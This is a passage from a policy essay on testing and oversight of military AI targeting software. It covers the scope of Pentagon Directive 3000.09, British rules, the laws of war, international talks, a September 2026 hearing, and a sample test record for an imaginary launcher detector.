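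The boundary is hard to draw in practice. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, but the definition includes weapons whose software finds possible targets and points them out to the operator. If an army installs the same launcher detector in an armed drone and in a headquarters program, the directive's testing rules apply to the drone's detector because it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. They may not apply to the headquarters program, even though it may mark the same lorry and lead to the same strike.

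The case for applying the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive is stronger if a targeting program also sends approved targets straight to a weapon, as Palantir's platform can. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily find out how it classifies Maven.

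The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, cover its AI in general, including advisory software. They call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Ordinary purchasing and testing rules can also apply, including a December 2024 manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems. But the directive's list of officials who must set standards, test and approve applies only to weapon systems.

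### Standards, tests and approval

The directive does not specify a required level of accuracy. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing test standards and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The Pentagon's AI chief issues guidance on testing the AI parts, and the military service that owns the weapon carries out the tests. DOT&E, the operational test office, approves the test plans for the largest programmes and any others it oversees, and judges whether those systems met the standard in realistic conditions.

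Under the directive, developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they need not eliminate all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, and it would not make much sense to set one accuracy figure for every system, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. But nobody can check whether a weapon's risk is "acceptable" until an official writes down a figure for it.

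Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials confirm, among other things, that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need".

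Semi-autonomous weapons skip this senior review and go through the normal purchasing process, with a written record of why they qualify. This exemption relies on the operator who selects the target to catch the software's mistakes. Operators often can't do this when they use the same evidence as the software, as the Patriot shootings showed.

The directive mainly requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither the 2023 version nor its predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US government told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. This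 is a good reason not to set one level for all weapons, but it doesn't explain why officials couldn't set a level for each weapon when they approve it.

### Updates and new theatres

An autonomous weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The military service must also monitor both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more tests. After the first operational tests, it must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. It should use simulation for these checks whenever feasible. If the results count towards an operational test, the Pentagon's separate rules on accrediting simulators apply.

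These triggers cover the right events. The Air Force's missile detector failed after the sensor and viewing angle changed, which a service should notice. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and someone has to judge whether a change qualifies before there are any new test results. For example, a supplier can retrain a detector and change all of its weights without changing the code.

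Frequent updates also use up test cases. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which encourages quick retraining. If a supplier delivered a new version every week and testers wanted 59 fresh launchers for each, they would need more than 3,000 launchers a year. Reusing the same 59 would avoid this, but developers would gradually tune the model to them. A workable compromise would be to test every version on a small, sealed set of real cases and save the full test for a new sensor, theatre or type of target.

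Suppliers can also change a model without telling its users. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum presents this as protection against suppliers who might switch off or weaken a system in wartime, but it would also give testers a chance to check an update before it arrives. It also orders faster adoption of the newest models from several vendors, so there will be more changes to check.

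In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The services can still test their own systems, but they are not neutral judges of systems they want soon.

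Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend placing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. These teams could test software on local terrain and sensors within days of a move. They would be more independent if they reported their results to someone other than the commander waiting for the software.

### American rules in flux

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its working methods around current AI. The White House memorandum then gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. It also set a 3 October deadline for standard methods of testing national-security AI, and officials may keep those methods classified.

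As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a directive newer than the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March as the most recent.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems. Gallego (2026) also asked which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm from such software. The current directive does not clearly answer either question. Just Security adds that AI agents which propose courses of action do not clearly fit any of the directive's categories.

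CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes solving this by treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much of Maven under the directive. The Pentagon would then have to decide where that system begins, since weather forecasts and fuel records also affect strikes.

Several bills in Congress would regulate the department's AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) published by Senator Chris Coons would have the department sort its AI capabilities, with some exceptions, by how much human judgment they need to limit the risk to its personnel and to civilians. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any AI that the department develops, buys or operates.

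The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of both bills in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them.

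The records could be more valuable than the repository, which can collect only the failures that somebody notices. With the records, Central Command might have been able to say whether software had helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The draft also gives DOT&E more work in the same year as the proposed budget cut.

### The British approach

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, whose current public version dates from November 2024. It covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, so it applies to software that only gives advice. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its AI.

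The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website. A related British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Both phrases are as open to interpretation as the American one. Britain is clearer about which software needs oversight, but a staff officer still couldn't tell from either phrase how accurate a launcher detector has to be.

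### Legal review and feasible precautions

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

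Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is a "means of warfare" that needs legal review. On a narrow reading, means of warfare are weapons and the equipment used to deliver force. Software that recommends a target injures nobody until a person acts on the recommendation, and a wider definition might also include maps and radios. On a broad reading, the test is the software's effect on an attack. If soldiers routinely strike the targets a program recommends, an error in the program can kill the same people as an error in a missile's guidance. Some uses of the software might also count as a new method of warfare, even if the program is not a means of warfare.

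The broad reading is more convincing for software that nominates targets or passes them to weapons than for a general database. But a review would not certify the software's accuracy. If a detector is right in only 31 percent of its findings, it can be lawful to use it to choose pictures for analysts to examine, but unlawful for a commander to attack every vehicle it flags. A legal review would be most useful if the lawyers demanded error rates for each intended use. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders would seldom know whether the lawyers had done so.

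The duty to take precautions applies however lawyers classify the software. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A commander with a minute to stop an incoming missile can check less than one who has had a building on a list for years, as happened with the school in Minab.

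The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether an object is a lawful target or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. They may use software to inform these judgements, but relying on a single system's output alone "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". The ICRC wants users to have time to think and to be able to question the output and check it against another source. It urges particular caution with software that makes predictions or recommends courses of action.

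The ICRC also warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways testers could not anticipate, and that test data representative of actual use is hard to find. But it does not set a minimum accuracy either.

### International declarations and talks

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) describes the political declaration on military AI that the United States presented that year. States that endorse it support giving each system a well-defined use, testing it throughout its life and training its users to avoid automation bias. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own ethical principles. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it is wider in scope than Directive 3000.09, but it is not legally binding and no outside body checks whether states carry it out.

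At UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove. The UN had hoped for a treaty by 2026, but states still disagree about how to define these weapons, as Just Security explains. Even a treaty might not cover software that leaves the choice of target to a person.

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the wider military use of AI in December 2024, and informal exchanges followed in June 2026. For those exchanges, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described how armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. The talks include decision-support systems but have not produced binding rules.

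### The cost of delay

Waiting for more tests also carries risks, because the commander meanwhile keeps using the existing process, which makes mistakes too, and an enemy launcher that staff find an hour late may already have fired. Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days, while people still decide what to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who quote him, expect the tools to save time and staff, but it is much harder to establish how many lives those savings protect.

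Speed can also increase civilian casualties. The ICRC points to US Army guidance that recommends "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, to reduce them.

An invented example shows when a test is worth the wait. Suppose a commander believes that a new tool has a 90 percent chance of saving ten lives a month and a 10 percent chance of costing 40. Using it untested saves five lives a month on average:

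0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

Now suppose a one-month test would reliably show which kind of tool it is. The commander gives up those five lives on average during the test, but afterwards uses the tool only if it works, which saves an average of nine a month. The extra four lives a month make up for the delay in about five weeks. If the test took a year, making up for the delay would take 15 months, and the war might be over by then.

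The example assumes that nobody would discover a bad tool by using it, which is fairly realistic because assessors recognise few wrong strikes. Delay is therefore a strong reason to oppose approvals that take years, but a weak reason to skip a short test on local data. A force can also run new software alongside its existing process for a few weeks and record the software's findings without acting on them.

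### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard five witnesses on whether human approval is enough. The hearing's official page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. The commission can draw attention to a problem but doesn't write legislation.

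Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Oliverio. She said AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

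In the experiments on operators, people deferred most to a machine when they were least able to check its advice, which partly supports Mysyshyn. But an operator with good independent evidence can still make a fast decision carefully.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. By these criteria, the launcher detector would need the same scrutiny in the headquarters program as in the drone. Chapa also warned that small changes in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output, which is a reason to test it under many conditions.

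### What a usable test record would state

Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask what a system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well people and software work together. They warn that unless the limits of a general-purpose assistant are clear, operators will use it for tasks nobody has tested it on. Commanders could find the answers to these questions in a short test record, like the one below for an imaginary launcher detector. The last column shows what Directive 3000.09 requires if the detector is part of a weapon.

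| Item | Example entry | Required for weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing drone pictures for analysts to examine; not tested for nominating targets | Yes |
| Origin of the data | 12,000 simulated pictures and 200 real ones of 14 launchers, none of them in the test set | Partly: data sources must be open to audit, but developers need not state the synthetic share |
| Real test cases per condition | Clear desert: found 59 of 59 launchers. Snow: 4 of 6. Forest: no tests | Partly: tests must be realistic, with no minimum number or breakdown |
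| Known failures | Mistakes fuel tankers for launchers; too confident when looking straight down | Partly: training must cover the system's limitations, with no standard list of failures |
| Operator trials | Analysts stopped 21 of 30 planted errors | Partly: operators need training and a clear display, but no measured rate of catching errors |
| Reasons to test again | New sensor, new theatre or new version of the model | Yes, though the service judges which changes matter |
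| Person who accepted the risk | Name, date and model version | Partly: named offices must approve most autonomous weapons, and other weapons follow ordinary purchasing rules |

If the detector only advises, the directive requires none of these items. The Pentagon's ethical principles still call for a defined use, tests within that use and auditable data sources. The Senate committee's draft would add records of target selection and reports of failures, which would help keep the list of known failures up to date. The laws of war do not prescribe a test record, but a commander who has to verify a target needs to know how far to trust the software's findings.

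A commander could use the example record straight away. If the 59 desert cases were independent, they support a miss rate below 5 percent in the desert. In snow, the detector found the target in four of six cases. That result is compatible with a recall anywhere from 22 to 96 percent, so the detector is almost untested for a winter campaign. The record contains no evidence about forests.

An enemy who obtained the record would learn to hide launchers among trees, so the armed force would have to keep parts of it secret. Analysts who use the detector would still need to see the entry on forests, or they might take an empty screen to mean that no launchers are there.
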